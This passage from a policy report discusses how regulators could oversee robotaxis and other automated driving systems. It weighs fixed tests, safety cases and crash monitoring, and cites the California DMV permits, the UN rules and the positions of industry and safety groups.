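Congress could impose narrower duties. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in July to create standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews. City transportation officials have the same concern, and crash counts would leave out most of the harm that worries them. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) urges NHTSA to include the needs of cities and first responders in its framework.

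California fills part of the federal gap. Its DMV grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Because the required mileage proves little about crashes, the DMV also collects data on events such as hard braking. It can restrict a permit later, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The permits are therefore provisional, and the power to restrict or revoke them protects people only if the state notices problems quickly.

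### Fixed tests, safety cases or records of harm

A fixed test is valuable because every company faces the same one. If Waymo and Tesla both had to avoid a child-sized dummy that runs out from behind an SUV, outsiders could compare the results without trusting either company's account. US law also favors such tests because it requires federal vehicle standards to be objective.

But if a manufacturer can be certain that it will pass a test, it can also tune its software to that test. In an extreme case, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests were running. NHTSA could make tuning harder by publishing a range of speeds, distances and lighting conditions and letting the laboratory choose the exact values. Manufacturers would then know the range of conditions they had to handle, but not the exact ones that would be tested.

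Tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on after waiting, so they would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped. A rule that takes more than two years to write also can't keep up with software that changes every few months.

A safety case can cover new hazards as soon as engineers discover them, and it can be written for a delivery truck as well as a robotaxi. Its value depends on whether the assessor can find its flaws. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the UN draft envisaged, and that a review before deployment would delay technology that could save lives. It wants NHTSA to require documentation and audit it, without making companies wait for approval.

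The Alliance may be right to doubt that officials have the capacity to judge safety cases, though it has an interest in avoiding review before deployment. But if officials can't judge a safety case before deployment, they will also struggle to judge it in an audit afterwards, when people are already riding in the cars. The argument about delay is stronger for a company with Waymo's record than for a newcomer, about which regulators know much less.

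The Alliance rejects the "competent and careful human driver" standard because nobody can measure it objectively yet, and proposes relying on the absence of unreasonable risk in the meantime. But this standard has no numerical threshold either. Companies and officials would still have to agree on how much risk is unreasonable, probably by comparing the ADS with some kind of human driver.

The industry also fears that American courts will make companies disclose their safety cases, and asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. Engineers who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to quote their doubts in court have a reason not to record them, and leaving them out makes a safety case much less useful. But broad protection would make it harder for injured people to prove that a company knew about a fault. A narrower rule could protect recorded doubts only if the engineers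 acted on them.

Monitoring outcomes avoids arguments about whether a test is realistic or an assessor is competent, but someone may be hurt before a fault is found. At the rate Cruise estimated for the fault behind its dragging crash, a fleet driving as much as Waymo did in the spring of 2026 would have such a collision between once every 18 days and once every six months. Crash monitoring would probably reveal the fault only after someone was injured.

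The groups that have taken public positions mostly accept a mixture. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run state licensing agencies, backed the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules in comments it sent to NHTSA in February (AAMVA, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, welcomed the rules because they would reduce confusion between national approaches (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the federation of motoring organizations, was more guarded, calling them the beginning of an evolving framework and not "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

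The European Transport Safety Council has already joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in seeking changes. When an ADS hands control to a person, they want it to keep the car safe until the handover is complete, and to stop the car safely if the person isn't ready in time. Their proposals concern cars that people can also drive, not robotaxis, but they show that the June text left much unsettled.

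End-to-end networks may force a larger revision. In October, Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether these networks need their own requirements, because officials may be unable to see why a network made a decision, reproduce a failure or find the cause of a crash. Waymo could trace its school bus failures to a change in prediction. If a company can report only that its network drove past the bus, an assessor will have little reason to accept that retraining has fixed the fault, and will need many more tests of cars waiting behind buses.
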